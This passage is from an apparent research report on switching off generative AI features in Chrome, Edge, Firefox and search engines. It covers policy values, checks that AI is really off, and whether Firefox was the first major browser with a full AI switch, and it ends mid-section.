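GenAILocalFoundationalModelSettings controls whether Chrome downloads its on-device model. Setting it to 0 or leaving it unset allows the download, while setting it to 1 prevents the download and removes any existing model. Google describes this policy separately from the general policy, GenAiDefaultSettings, and does not list it among the features the general policy covers. An administrator who wants neither the AI features nor the 4 GB model file should set both policies.

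Chrome supported the model policy before version 147, the 2026 release that Windows Report gives as the start of support. STIG Viewer (2025), a site that reproduces US military security requirements, listed the policy in May 2025 with a required value of 1. The same requirements block AI in Chrome's developer tools with a value of 2, because that policy uses the three-value scale.

### A guide that sets everything to 1

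Yogyata J., in *How to Disable Google Chrome AI Features*, tells Windows users to create seven policies in the Registry and set all of them to 1. The guide expects this to turn off AI Mode, Gemini, writing help and tab organising. By Google's definitions, it would do much less:

| Policy | What the guide's value does | Value that turns the feature off |
|---|---|---|
| GenAiDefaultSettings | nothing, because Chrome ignores it in the Registry | 2, in Google's console only |
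| HelpMeWriteSettings | leaves the feature on | 2 |
| TabOrganizerSettings | leaves the feature on | 2 |
| HistorySearchSettings | leaves the feature on | 2 |
| CreateThemesSettings | leaves the feature on | 2 |
| TabCompareSettings | leaves the feature on | 2 |
| SearchContentSharingSettings | stops the sharing of pages and files with AI Mode | 1 |
| GeminiSettings | missing from the guide, so Gemini stays | 1 |
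| AIModeSettings | missing from the guide, so AI Mode stays | 1 |

Only one of the seven policies turns anything off. Five others only stop Google from using data from those features to improve its models, which it may do by default in an unmanaged browser.

The first row is based on Google's statement that administrators can set GenAiDefaultSettings only in its Admin console. In a forum post, *Requesting ability to disable GenAI features that google is rolling out*, a Brave user describes setting the policy in the Registry instead. After an update, Brave, which uses Chromium's code, reported that it was ignoring the policy because it did not come from "a cloud source". Even if Chrome accepted the guide's value, a general setting of 1 would still allow Gemini.

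This mistake is easy to miss because the guide tells readers to check for the policies on Chrome's policy page, where most would be listed as active even though the features were still running.

Pureinfotech's guide uses the right numbers. It sets twelve policies, five of them to 1 and seven to 2:

| Set to 1 | Set to 2 |
|---|---|
| AIModeSettings | HelpMeWriteSettings |
| GeminiSettings | CreateThemesSettings |
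| GeminiActOnWebSettings | DevToolsGenAiSettings |
| SearchContentSharingSettings | HistorySearchSettings |
| GenAILocalFoundationalModelSettings | TabCompareSettings |
| | TabOrganizerSettings |
| | AutofillPredictionSettings |

This is the better list for a home user, but it leaves out Google Lens and automated password changes, which Google counts among its generative AI features. It also can't cover later features, so the user has to add a policy for each new one.

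### Edge's separate policies

#### Connected Feature Control

The closest thing Edge has to a general policy is Connected Feature Control, which manages features that use Microsoft's cloud services. These include translation, the writing tool Compose, automatic tab grouping and shopping recommendations. Microsoft gives it three modes:

| Mode | Effect |
|---|---|
| Off | all connected features are on |
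| Level 1 | only features that recognise sensitive content are on |
| Level 2 | only features that recognise sensitive content and meet the organisation's data-handling rules are on |

"Off" turns off the control itself, so an administrator who chooses it to get rid of AI will leave every feature running. The modes sort features by how they handle data, not by whether they use AI. Level 2 therefore leaves on an AI feature that meets the rules and can turn off a feature that has no AI. Administrators can make exceptions for individual features.

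Microsoft began a preview of Edge Connected Feature Control (CFC) in late August 2025 and planned a general release for November, according to its *Configure and manage connected experiences with Edge Connected Feature Control (CFC)* (2025). Devicebase's *Admins can now configure policies for Edge for Business across macOS* (2025) shows that the release notes for Edge 142 listed it on 20 November. Microsoft's help page still lists it as a preview, which is probably out of date. CFC works only on Windows, and few home users will have the two things it requires, which are Microsoft's cloud console for Edge and Entra ID, its system for work and school accounts.

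#### Model downloads

Edge and Chrome use the same policy name, GenAILocalFoundationalModelSettings, and the same values to control their on-device models, but Edge's policy goes under SOFTWARE\Policies\Microsoft\Edge in the Registry. Edge has supported it on Windows and Macs since version 132 and on Android since version 147. Setting it to 1 blocks the download and deletes an existing model, without a restart, according to Microsoft's *Settings for GenAI local foundational model*. The policy also applies to people signed in with a personal Microsoft account, so home users can rely on it.

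Microsoft's page says that without the policy, Edge downloads the model automatically, but Windows Report wrote that Edge does not download models aggressively in the background. Setting the policy to 1 prevents the download.

#### Copilot

Microsoft divides control of Copilot among several policies. This table combines its Microsoft policy list for Edge 148 with the explanations in CloudInfra's *Configuring Copilot in Microsoft Edge via Intune*:

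| Policy | What it controls | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft365CopilotChatIconEnabled | the Copilot button in the toolbar | work accounts, Edge 139 or later |
| EdgeEntraCopilotPageContext | whether Copilot in the side pane can read the page | work accounts, Edge 130 or later |
| ShareBrowsingHistoryWithCopilotSearchAllowed | sharing work-related history with Copilot Search | work accounts with a Copilot licence |
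| CopilotNewTabPageEnabled | the Copilot new tab page | Edge 148 or later |
| ComposeInlineEnabled | Copilot's writing assistance | Edge for Business |
| EdgeCopilotEnabled | Copilot as a whole | Android and iPhones only |

Asböck's *How to prevent Microsoft Edge from sharing browsing history* recommends the last policy for removing the Copilot button, but Microsoft's *Enable Copilot* says that Windows and macOS do not support the policy.

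Administrators also used to be able to hide the Copilot Chat button in Edge by turning off the sidebar with the HubsSidebarEnabled policy. This stopped working in Edge 141, according to Topedia's *New Intune policy to disable the Copilot Chat button in Edge* (2025). Microsoft (2026) then announced that, from June, sidebar and extension policies would no longer affect Copilot Chat. CloudInfra still describes disabling the sidebar as a way to turn off Copilot Chat.

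### The three browsers compared

| Question | Firefox | Chrome | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there one policy for all the browser's AI? | yes, AIControls | nearly, GenAiDefaultSettings, plus one for the model | no |
| Does it cover later features? | yes, if Mozilla adds them to the policy | yes, according to Google | no, new features often need their own policies |
| Can the administrator make exceptions? | yes, with a feature's own key | yes, with a feature's own policy | yes, since most policies are separate |
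| Can the user make exceptions? | yes, where "Locked" is false | not where the policy is mandatory | only for features the administrator has left alone |
| Can a home user apply it without a cloud console? | yes | only the policies for individual features | only some policies, such as the one for model downloads |

Home users gain the least from Firefox's policy, because the ordinary switch already does nearly the same thing. In Chrome, a policy can remove buttons that the settings can't, but the user has to keep the list up to date. In Edge, the main Copilot policies don't apply to personal accounts, so most home users still depend on the settings.

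## How to check that AI is off, and what no browser setting reaches

One guide advised setting Chrome's policies to 1. People who did so could see most of the policies listed as active while the AI features kept running, so a control that shows "off" needs a second check. Search engines, websites, extensions and operating systems also have their own AI, which can stay on regardless of the browser's settings.

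### A check for any browser

1. Note the browser's version and take a screenshot of its AI settings.
2. Look for AI buttons in the toolbar, the sidebar and the new tab page. Then type a question in the address bar, right-click a page and some selected text, click in a text box, and try any keyboard shortcut that used to open the assistant.
3. Open the browser's policy or configuration page and compare the values there with the intended ones.
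4. Look for downloaded models.
5. Restart the browser and repeat steps 2 to 4.
6. Repeat them after an update, and compare the settings with the screenshot.

Someone with separate browser profiles for work and home should check both. Browsers update so often that few people will check every time. Checking every couple of months, and whenever the release notes announce an AI feature, is more realistic.

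Missing buttons prove little by themselves, because Gemini and Copilot can both stay available after the user hides theirs. The browser's internal pages, which open from the address bar, give better evidence:

| Browser | Policy or configuration page | Model page | What to expect with AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | about:config (about:policies on a managed computer) | about:addons, then On-Device AI | browser.ai.control.default reads "blocked", and the On-Device AI item is missing |
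| Chrome | chrome://policy | chrome://on-device-internals | any AI policies have the right values, and no model is installed |
| Edge | edge://policy | edge://on-device-internals | the same as in Chrome |

In Firefox, about:policies shows only what an administrator has set. On most home computers that page is empty even when Block AI enhancements is on, so home users should look at about:config instead, without changing anything there. The preference name in the table comes from Mozilla's April 2026 code.

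In Chrome and Edge, the policy page is also empty for people who use only the ordinary settings. If it lists an AI policy, the value shows whether the policy turns the feature off, while an "OK" status means only that the browser has accepted the policy.

According to Mozilla, if Firefox has no On-Device AI item, neither the browser nor its extensions are using optional local models. The Chrome and Edge model pages are for developers and may change. They can also load a model, so it is safest to read only the model status there. Chrome users can instead check whether the OptGuideOnDeviceModel folder on their disk still contains weights.bin.

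Checking for a model is most useful to people who had one before they turned AI off. Someone who never used Firefox's AI features, or whose computer lacks the space for Chrome's model, would find no model even with AI on.

### What a failed check looks like

The clearest failure is a feature that still works even though its control is set to off. For example, if Firefox suggests names for tab groups after the user has blocked them, the switch has failed for that feature. Mozilla says that blocking should remove the suggestions and the chatbot's place in the sidebar.

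A leftover model is also a bad sign. Make Tech Easier's *How to Disable On-Device AI Models in Firefox to Enhance Privacy* names some of the models on Firefox's page: Smart Tab Embedding and Smart-Tab Topic, which are for tab grouping, and SmolLM2-360M-Instruct-GGUF, which is for link previews. If one remains after the user has blocked everything, Firefox may have failed to delete it, or the user may have made an exception and forgotten it. The model could also belong to an extension, so the user should select it and read what it is for before removing it. In Chrome, the equivalent failure is a weights.bin file that comes back after a restart while "On-device AI" is off.

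Other results only look like failures. An AI answer on a Google results page comes from Google's website, not from the browser. A home user who has set a Chrome policy may see a notice that an organisation manages the browser, which is a normal effect of the policy.

Reports that settings turn back on by themselves, such as Dormann's about iOS 27, come mostly from individual users. They are good reasons to check but weak evidence of a general fault. The user may have opened a different profile, or the update may have added a new feature with its own control. Screenshots of the same control in the same profile before and after the update, with version numbers, would be much stronger evidence.

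### Recording the browser's network traffic

These checks all rely on what the browser displays or stores. To see what it sends, a tester can record its network traffic with Wireshark, a free program. Browsers encrypt most of their traffic with TLS, so an ordinary recording shows roughly which servers the browser contacted, when, and how much data it sent, but not the data itself. Wireshark can decrypt the recording if the tester has the browser save its encryption keys to a file.

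The most informative test records the browser's network requests during the same actions with AI on and off. The tester could start with a new profile, leave the browser idle for a while, open a fixed set of pages, select some text and group some tabs. The tester would then turn AI off, restart the browser and repeat the same actions. Requests that appear only in the first recording probably come from the AI features. Browsers also contact servers at irregular times to check for updates, so each half of the test needs several runs.

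In *Thin Line*, a Linux Magazine article, Quabeck (2026) used Wireshark, TLS decryption and a series of controlled tests to find out what Firefox's Block AI enhancements switch does and how the browser handles trackers and advertising. The introduction mentions "problems uncovered" and adds that they are not confined to one browser or company. It doesn't say whether any of them concern the AI switch, and they may not, since the article also covers trackers and advertising. The detailed results are in the paid article, and the introduction alone doesn't show whether the switch works. Quabeck tested no other browser, so the results can't be used to rank Firefox against Chrome or Edge.

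The introduction lists six features under the switch, while Mozilla listed five at launch. The extra one seems to be a duplicate, because the introduction lists "link previews with key points" and "AI link previews" separately.

A decrypted capture could prove that a browser sent a page's text to an AI service after the user had turned AI off, but not that the browser never does so. The result applies only to one version on one computer during the recording, and browser makers often release features to some users before others.

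A capture can also miss AI that runs locally. If Firefox used an already downloaded model to name a tab group, it would not need to send anything, so the tester would also have to check the model page. A capture also can't show what a company does with the data it receives. Without decrypting the traffic, the tester can't tell whether contact with an AI server is harmless, as Edge's reported background requests to Copilot may be.

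### AI answers in Google

AI Overviews, the answers above Google's search results, are a core part of the search engine and users cannot turn them off, according to Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*. PPC Land's *You can't turn off AI search* (2026) reports that Google once offered a toggle in Search Labs, its programme for experiments, but removed it when it released the feature widely in May 2024.

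Users can still avoid most of the answers:

| Method | How long it lasts | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Add "-ai" to the end of the search | one search | unsuitable for searches about AI |
| Choose the Web filter under the search box | one search | hides news boxes and fact panels too |
| Make the Web filter the default | until the user changes it | takes some setting up |
| Install an extension that hides the answers | while it is installed | Google still generates them |

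The first method uses an old search command, a minus sign that excludes the word after it. It is reliable as long as the search has nothing to do with AI, according to *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search, But You Can Avoid It* (Corbett, 2026).

The Web filter shows only links to web pages. If it isn't visible, it may be under "More". As of October 2026, Corbett gives these steps for making it the default in Chrome:

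1. Type chrome://settings/searchEngines in the address bar.
2. Under "Site search", click Add.
3. Enter any name, and repeat it in the "Shortcut" box.
4. In the last box, paste `{google:baseURL}search?q=%s&udm=14` and click Save.
5. Click the three-dot button beside the new entry, which may be under "Additional sites", and choose "Make default".

Adding the code udm=14 to a Google search address opens the Web results. Corbett found that the address bar then offered fewer suggestions and no longer worked as a calculator. PPC Land adds that the code doesn't affect AI Mode and that iPhone users can't make it the default in Safari, which doesn't let them edit search addresses. People who don't want to change settings can search through a site such as udm14.com, which adds the code for them.

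Extensions that hide Google's AI answers keep the news boxes and fact panels, but Google still generates the answers, as Engadget's *How to turn off Google's AI Overviews in web searches* points out. The Web filter is the better choice for people who object to the computing involved.

Two newer Google controls don't turn off AI answers for people searching, though they are easy to mistake for an off switch. In June 2026, Google gave website owners a way to keep their pages out of AI answers. On 30 November, it announced a setting that lets people keep their Search, Maps and Shopping history but opt out of AI training on it (*We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History*, 2026). This setting is worth turning on for privacy.

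#### The dispute over schools

Schools have had the same difficulty. In November 2026 the New York Times reported that schools that banned Google's AI would lose access to its search engine. Senator Bernie Sanders called this "extortion". According to Tangermann (2026), in *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews*, Google replied that it was giving schools "more choice, not less", and that its AI answers for schools would guide students through problems step by step. The article is openly hostile to Google, but its main objection is sound. Schools still can't choose Google search without AI answers, even though guided answers may well be better for students.

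By the end of the month, the Los Angeles school district had blocked AI Overviews with another company's filter (Bonggolto, 2026, *LAUSD blocks Google AI Overviews for students over privacy and accuracy concerns*). So an organisation can block them without Google's help, though home users are unlikely to do this when they can use the Web filter.

### AI answers in Bing

Microsoft offers a real but inconvenient off switch for AI in Bing, its search engine. It removed Bing's setting for AI responses during 2025, then released a replacement in June 2026, an extension for Chrome and Edge called Microsoft Bing AI Search Choice. *Bing's AI-off switch for Chrome also makes Bing the default search engine* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Microsoft described the extension on its official search blog on 11 November, when it was still a preview.

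The user installs the extension, opens its panel and turns off "Enable AI Features". The choice then applies to every Bing search. Firefox's switch works the opposite way, as the user turns it on to block AI.

Installing the extension also makes Bing the browser's default search engine, and users cannot get the AI toggle without this change. When the extension first came out, the Chrome version also opened Bing on every new tab, according to PPC Land's *Bing now lets you turn off AI search results with one click* (2026). Windows Central's *Microsoft admits people don't want AI in search* says the change of default makes sense because the toggle works only on Bing. That doesn't explain why the change is compulsory, since people could install the toggle and still search elsewhere. The change makes little difference to most Edge users, because Bing is already Edge's default. But a Chrome user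 who has just made Google's Web filter the default would lose that setting.

Adding "-ai" to the end of a Bing search, as in "why is the sky blue -ai", removes the AI answer from that search. This is simpler than installing the extension and also works in Firefox. Rijo notes that Microsoft hasn't said whether it also excludes pages that contain the word "AI", as a minus sign normally would. People researching AI may therefore get more complete results from the extension.

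Microsoft says its research shows that users want to choose whether AI is involved in each session, but it has published no figures. The claim is narrower than Windows Central's headline, because someone who wants a choice may still want AI some of the time.

### Other search engines

Switching search engines may be easier than working around Google's AI features. The simplest option is noai.duckduckgo.com, the AI-free version that DuckDuckGo introduced in January 2026, according to Windows Central's *Is Bing search minus AI better than Google?*. DuckDuckGo gets many of its results from Bing, so it also offers something close to Bing without the extension. Users can hide AI-generated pictures with a separate filter in the Images tab.

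PPC Land compared several others in June 2026:

| Search engine | How to avoid AI answers | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Startpage | nothing to turn off | none noted |
| Qwant | search without signing in | signed-in users may see AI answers |
| Ecosia | turn off "Overviews" in the settings | the setting appears only in some regions |
| Brave Search | add summary=0 to the search address | does not affect the Ask Brave chatbot |
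| Yahoo | use the tabs for images or news | no control for ordinary web results |
| Perplexity | use another search engine | every answer comes from AI |

Startpage suits people who like Google's results, because it passes searches to Google or Bing without the user's identity and returns the links without the AI answers.

### Chatbots on websites

A shop's AI assistant or a bank's support chatbot is part of the website, so Firefox's switch and Chrome's Gemini settings don't affect it. To find out where an AI panel comes from, the user can open a different website. If the panel disappears, it probably belonged to the first site. If it stays, the user can turn off extensions, which Firefox's Troubleshoot Mode does temporarily. A panel that is still there after both tests most likely comes from the browser or the operating system.

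The exception is a website that uses a model supplied by the browser, such as Gemini Nano. If the user turns that model off, the site can still send the same request to a model on its own servers.

### Extensions that bring their own AI

The "Block AI enhancements" switch stops extensions from running models through Firefox itself. When the switch is off, extensions can download models only from Mozilla's own collection or from approved organisations on Hugging Face. When Mozilla published *WebExtensions AI API*, the two approved organisations were Mozilla and Xenova, which together had more than a thousand models.

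Other extensions connect to AI outside the browser, and the switch doesn't stop them. For example, Nazeem's *Page Assist*, which had about 8,900 users on Mozilla's extension site, adds a sidebar where Firefox users can chat with an AI model about PDFs and other documents. It can connect to Ollama, a program that runs models on the user's own computer, or to other services that accept requests in OpenAI's format. The sidebar can still work when Firefox's switch is on and the browser passes every check on its internal pages.

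An AI extension that uses an online service has to send text to that service, while one that uses Ollama running locally can keep the text on the computer. A complete check therefore includes the browser's list of extensions, and removing an unwanted AI extension is the surest way to turn it off.

### The operating system

AI features built into Windows or macOS can appear beside or inside a browser window. For example, a writing tool in a Mac's right-click menu may come from Apple Intelligence, in which case a Firefox setting won't remove it.

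On Windows 11, the taskbar search box can show Bing web results whichever browser a person uses. Microsoft is introducing controls under Settings > Privacy & security > Search that turn these results off, according to ChannelNews' *Microsoft Finally Lets Windows 11 Users Remove Bing From Search*. Users can also turn off suggestions from the Microsoft Store, which leaves search almost entirely local. These controls remove all web results, not just AI ones, but they don't turn off Copilot or other AI elsewhere in Windows.

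## Whether Firefox was the first major browser with a full switch

Among the four largest desktop browsers, Firefox was the first to have its own full switch. Opera had a single off switch for AI earlier, by December 2025, and DuckDuckGo probably had one from July 2025. Whether Firefox was the first major browser to have one, as is usually claimed, therefore depends mostly on whether Opera counts as major.

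### Who said Firefox was first

The claim comes from technology sites, which covered the switch after Mozilla announced it on 2 February 2026 and before its release on 24 February. Velasco's *Firefox Becomes First Major Browser With A Full AI Kill Switch* makes the claim in its headline but does not compare Firefox's switch with any other browser's controls. Da Costa's *Firefox Is Now The Only Browser With An AI Kill Switch* makes the stronger claim that no other browser has one. It cites the few ways to opt out in Chrome and Edge, but does not mention Opera, Brave or DuckDuckGo.

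The word "only" was already wrong when da Costa wrote it, and other writers were more careful. TechRadar's *‘Someone is actually reading the room’* said that "very few browsers" had such a switch, and that users of Brave and DuckDuckGo could also turn AI off. The security company Malwarebytes said that DuckDuckGo had made its AI optional after a user vote and that Vivaldi had refused AI earlier. PPC Land also mentioned DuckDuckGo's setting.

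Two articles from that month are relevant to the claim, but they concern only Edge and don't cover the smaller browsers. Windows Central's *Firefox's new AI kill switch reminds me that Edge still doesn't have* correctly reported that Edge had no comparable one-click control, and Pureinfotech was also right that Edge had no all-in-one off switch.

Mozilla has not claimed to be first in its main posts about the switch. On release day it wrote that "Other browsers force AI features on users", which was too sweeping, since Opera and DuckDuckGo users could already turn AI off. In August its chief executive, Enzor-DeMeo, made a similar complaint about companies in general. Adam Fishman, Mozilla's vice-president of product, has come closest to claiming it was first, calling the switch "a feature that I have not seen any other browser do" in Techlore's *Is Firefox AI Private?*. Fishman was referring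 to the deletion of local models and the end of marketing messages as well as the features themselves, which is close to the six tests, but was speaking only from personal knowledge of other browsers.

### Which browsers count as major

"Major browser" has no agreed definition, so it is best to try more than one threshold and see whether the answer changes. Desktop traffic is the fairest measure because Mozilla first released the switch on desktop computers. Four browsers meet a threshold of 3% of desktop traffic, and lowering it to 1% adds Opera.

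The figures below come from TechnologyChecker's *Firefox Market Share Q3 2026* (2026), which uses data from Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. They exclude traffic that Cloudflare identifies as coming from bots. The September figures are provisional.

| Browser | All devices, February 2026 | All devices, September 2026 | Desktop, mid-June to mid-July 2026 | Major? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
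| Chrome | 68.33% | 68.58% | 68.34% | on both thresholds |
| Edge | 6.44% | 6.92% | 14.59% | on both |
| Firefox | 3.74% | 3.64% | 7.59% | on both |
| Safari | 18.03% | 18.02% | 7.02% | on both |
| Opera | 1.36% | 1.20% | 2.32% | on the loose one only |
| Samsung Internet | 1.88% | 1.46% | 0.13% | on neither |

These six browsers account for about 99.8% of the September traffic, so DuckDuckGo, Brave, Vivaldi and Waterfox miss both thresholds. Their real shares may be somewhat larger, because some Chromium-based browsers identify themselves to websites as Chrome.

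StatCounter, which counts page views on sites that carry its tracking tag, put Firefox at 6.11% of desktop use in September, compared with Cloudflare's 7.26%. The trend can also differ between trackers. Cubbins (2026), in *Latest desktop browser stats suggest Firefox is losing steam*, reported a desktop share of 5.64% in November, up from 4.26% a year earlier, while Cloudflare's figure fell from 8.04% in the third quarter of 2025 to 7.40% in the third quarter of 2026. All of these figures put Firefox above the strict threshold.

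Leaving Opera out is harder to justify. Velasco gave Firefox's share as 2.23% and still called it major. *Internet Browser Statistics, History and Facts 2026* (Expanded Ramblings) reports StatCounter's January 2026 shares across all devices as 2.62% for Firefox and 1.95% for Opera, and a line between those two numbers looks arbitrary. Opera also claims 100 million monthly desktop users, according to *Opera passe la barre des 100 millions d'utilisateurs sur bureau* (Belfiore, 2026). However, Firefox is more than three times Opera's size in Cloudflare's desktop figures, so the strict threshold is defensible as long as whoever uses it states it.

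### The rivals in order of date

This table includes controls that only administrators can use, and two browsers whose makers refused to build in an assistant.

| Date | Browser and control | Clearest failure on the six tests | Other failures or doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Chrome: GenAiDefaultSettings policy | ordinary users can't reach it | deleting the model takes a second policy |
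| July 2025 | Edge: Copilot Mode toggle | it left some AI features on | Edge kept promoting the mode, and an update removed the toggle in May 2026 |
| July 2025 | DuckDuckGo: Duck.ai setting | none found | no promise about later features |
| August 2025 | Edge: Connected Feature Control (preview) | ordinary users can't reach it | it sorts features by how they handle data, not by whether they use AI |
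| August 2025 | Vivaldi: no assistant | no switch to test | the refusal has conditions |
| September 2025 | Safari: Apple Intelligence toggle on version 26 systems | it did not survive the update to version 27 | it belonged to the operating system |
| October 2025 | Firefox: GenerativeAI policy | ordinary users can't reach it | it left out translation and PDF alt text |
| December 2025 | Opera: main Opera AI switch | none found | no promise about later features, and possibly a separate ChatGPT option |
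| December 2025 | Waterfox: no language models | no switch to test | the refusal depends on one developer |
| No clear date | Brave: settings for Leo | there are several controls, not one | some traces need a flag or a policy |
| 24 February 2026 | Firefox: Block AI enhancements | none | desktop only until May, and some results depend on Mozilla's promises |

#### Google's policy

Google introduced a single control over most of Chrome's AI about 15 months before Mozilla's switch, and Google's control also covers features added later. Mozilla was therefore not the first to offer a way to block AI features in advance, but it added a version that anyone can find in the settings.

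#### Apple's toggle

Under the strict threshold, Apple's old toggle is the strongest challenge to the claim that Firefox was first. It was an ordinary setting, and in February 2026 it still turned off the AI in Safari, which is also a major browser. None of the articles that called Firefox the first or only browser with a full switch discussed this.

Apple's toggle was not a browser setting, and using it to turn off AI in Safari also turned off AI features in the rest of the system. That is enough to support the claim that Firefox was first, but only if the claim is about a switch inside the browser. Apple also removed the toggle in version 27, just as Safari gained more AI, but this argument relies on hindsight because nobody could have known in February that Apple would do so.

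#### Opera's main switch

Opera is the only rival above the loose threshold with a setting much like Firefox's. Opera (2025) announced on 1 December that it was bringing its new assistant to more than 80 million users. *Opera AI launches for Opera One, GX, and Air* (Fla, 2025) reports the wider launch that month and mentions controls for turning the features on or off. Firefox's toggle first appeared in the Nightly test build the following January, according to TechSpot, so Opera was ahead even if test builds count.

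Opera did not have a full switch much earlier than that. According to Opera's old FAQ, desktop users could only show or hide its previous assistant, Aria, in the sidebar. An April 2025 forum thread, *Can't stop Aria extension from running*, includes a complaint that the writing assistant could not be turned off.

The case against counting Opera's switch as a full one rests on a separate ChatGPT option that TrishTech reported. But TrishTech's list of Opera's AI features is almost the same as Mozilla's launch list for Firefox, including PDF alt text and the same five chatbots. TrishTech may have copied the list from an article about Firefox, so its guide is a poor source on what Opera's switch covers. The ChatGPT option may still exist, but it needs to be checked in Opera itself before it is used to rule Opera out.

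The remaining difference is in how the switches treat later features. Mozilla promised in its first announcement to block "current and future" generative AI features, while Opera's description of its switch contains no such promise. Opera's switch may well cover new functions that Opera adds to the same assistant, so in February 2026 the difference was mostly one of wording. Firefox's case has become stronger since then because Mozilla has put three more features under its switch, and there is no similar record for Opera.

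#### DuckDuckGo and the browsers without an assistant

DuckDuckGo's setting is probably older than Opera's and is just as easy to use. It falls outside the claim only because the browser is small. Vivaldi and Waterfox have no assistant, so they can't be the first to let users turn one off, but both were options before February 2026 for anyone who wanted a browser without a chatbot.

### Three objections to Firefox's own switch

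Even without rivals, there are reasons to doubt that Firefox had a full switch in February 2026.

#### It leaves out traditional machine learning

Firefox's switch doesn't stop every system that classifies or ranks things, though a person who reads "full AI kill switch" literally could expect it to. The best defense of the claim is that it concerns generative AI, and the rivals' controls have much the same limit. Chrome's policy covers a list of generative features, and Opera's switch covers an assistant. Firefox's switch arguably goes further than it needs to, because it also blocks translation. Enzor-DeMeo describes translation as machine learning and generative AI as the part of machine learning that creates new content. This defense works for the definition of a full switch used here, but not for Velasco's headline, which isn't limited to generative AI.

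#### It came to desktop computers first

Firefox users on phones did not get the same control until 19 May, so a claim about February should specify the desktop version. The delay matters less than it would for most browsers, because about nine in ten Firefox sessions are on desktop computers, according to TechnologyChecker. Opera's main switch was also for its desktop browsers. Neither Google nor Microsoft released an equivalent between February and May, so the delay did not let either of them release one first.

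#### Users had to edit hidden preferences for months

Before adding the switch, Mozilla let administrators block several AI features, but everyone else had to edit the browser's internal preferences. Windows Report's *Firefox now lets you disable AI* listed nine preferences to change by hand to disable most, though not necessarily all, of the AI. Users and administrators had already complained about privacy, copyright, processor use and battery drain. Enzor-DeMeo says that Mozilla sped up work on the switch after the backlash to its plans for an AI browser.

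This is a fair criticism of Mozilla, and it makes "first" sound like more praise than Mozilla deserves. Opera released its switch with its rebuilt assistant, while Mozilla released Firefox's after many of the features it blocks. But Firefox's switch could be late and still come before its major rivals' switches. The months of hidden preferences show that Firefox had no full switch in 2025, and nobody who calls it first claims otherwise. Those months would count against the claim only if a major rival had released a full switch during that time, and under the strict threshold none did.

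### The claim that the evidence supports

On 24 February 2026, Firefox became the first of the four most-used desktop browsers to have its own ordinary setting for blocking all its generative AI features, including any added later. It was still the only one of the four in early December 2026.

If Opera counts as a major browser, Firefox was not the first with a single off switch. It was at most the first to promise that an ordinary setting would also block future AI features. This narrower claim is less certain because it depends on Opera not having made the same promise earlier. An Opera help page or release note from December 2025 showing that the main switch would also cover later features would disprove it.

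## Whether the switch won over people who distrust AI

No published evidence shows that the switch brought people who distrust AI to Firefox. In the months after its release, about 1% of users turned AI off completely, and Mozilla's count of monthly users stayed at roughly 200 million. The switch may still have persuaded some unhappy users to stay, but nobody has published a measurement of that.

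### From AI Window to the switch

In November 2025 Mozilla announced a plan for AI Window, which became Smart Window. People could open it if they wanted help from AI, or keep using ordinary and private windows as before, according to *Mozilla introduces AI Window in Firefox* (Paul, 2025).

On 16 December Mozilla promoted Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, the general manager of Firefox, to chief executive. The company was trying to present itself as a private and independent alternative to the big technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mozilla Elevates Firefox Boss to CEO as Company Adapts to AI Era* (2025). In a first post as chief executive, quoted in *New Mozilla CEO*, Enzor-DeMeo called AI "something people can easily turn off". Enzor-DeMeo also wrote in the post that Firefox would become a modern AI browser, according to MediaPost's *Firefox Must Adopt AI, Mozilla's New CEO Says*,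 and announced an "AI Mode" for 2026 with a choice of models from several companies, according to Slashdot's *Mozilla's New CEO Bets Firefox's Future on AI*.

Many users paid more attention to the phrase "AI browser" than to the promise of a choice. PPC Land quoted one who wrote "I absolutely DO NOT WANT AI in my browser" and another who warned that Mozilla would lose its most loyal users. The developers of Waterfox and Pale Moon, two smaller browsers derived from Firefox, responded that theirs would stay free of AI features.

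Before the end of the month, Firefox developer Jake Archibald promised a "kill switch" in a coming version, according to TechSpot's *Firefox will add an AI "kill switch" after community pushback*. Mozilla put the switch into a test build in January and released it on 24 February, ten weeks after the announcement that had prompted the pushback. It also invited users to question its staff on Reddit two days later.

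Enzor-DeMeo, the new chief executive, has since called the backlash "a gut punch" and said it was deserved. By this account, it was only one reason to hurry, because Enzor-DeMeo was also tired of seeing AI pop up everywhere.

### What the critics wanted

Critics wanted different things. In a support thread, *Disabling AI in Firefox/Preventing future AI activation*, one user asked how to stop Mozilla from enabling any AI feature without a specific opt-in. Mozilla replied that more controls would arrive in the first quarter of 2026. Herb Burgleman objected that the way to opt out should have come before the features did. Mozilla delivered the controls on time, but it could no longer meet his objection because the features were already out.

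The former Mozilla employee who writes hidde.blog found most of the features sensible but asked for more than a switch, including plenty of room on the roadmap for work unrelated to AI, honesty about the risks, and less hype.

| What critics asked for | Does the switch provide it? |
|---|---|
| A way to turn off all generative AI in Firefox | yes |
| No AI features on offer until the user asks for them | no, Firefox still offers them unless the user blocks them |
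| No AI in Firefox for anyone | no |
| Less harm from AI to other people | no |

Mozilla has responded that Firefox can serve people on both sides. It wrote in its annual report post that some of its users love AI and others "hate it, and don't want any of it". In September it added a third group, people who are curious but want to go at their own pace, and said there was no single right level of AI. The head of Firefox had made the same argument in August, in an interview for *Striking the right balance* (Moore, 2026).

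This answer treats distrust of AI as a personal preference. That is fair to people who just want a quiet browser, but it doesn't help those who object to AI's effects on artists, students or the electricity grid.

On release day, Mozilla said that other browsers force AI on users. Critics had said the same about Firefox two months earlier, in December. Burgleman wrote that Mozilla was behaving as one would expect of Meta, Google or Microsoft, and hidde.blog complained that AI was "forced on people". The switch made Mozilla's claim easier to defend, but people who remembered the earlier criticism had reason to find it somewhat hypocritical.

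### How many people turned AI off

In August 2026 Enzor-DeMeo published the only figures so far on how people use the switch, and wrote that "almost nobody used it." In the months after launch, about 1% of users turned AI off completely and 3% turned off specific features.

The best base for turning these into numbers of people is Firefox's count of about 200 million monthly active users. Two Mozilla engineers, Mansfeld and Inden (2026), gave that figure in *A Browser's Perspective* at an internet standards meeting in July.

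| Group | Share | Out of 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Turned AI off completely | about 1% | about 2 million |
| Turned off specific features | 3% | about 6 million |
| Both groups, if nobody is in both | about 4% | about 8 million |

Two million is a small share of Firefox's users but a lot of people to call "almost nobody". It is still a rough estimate, for several reasons:

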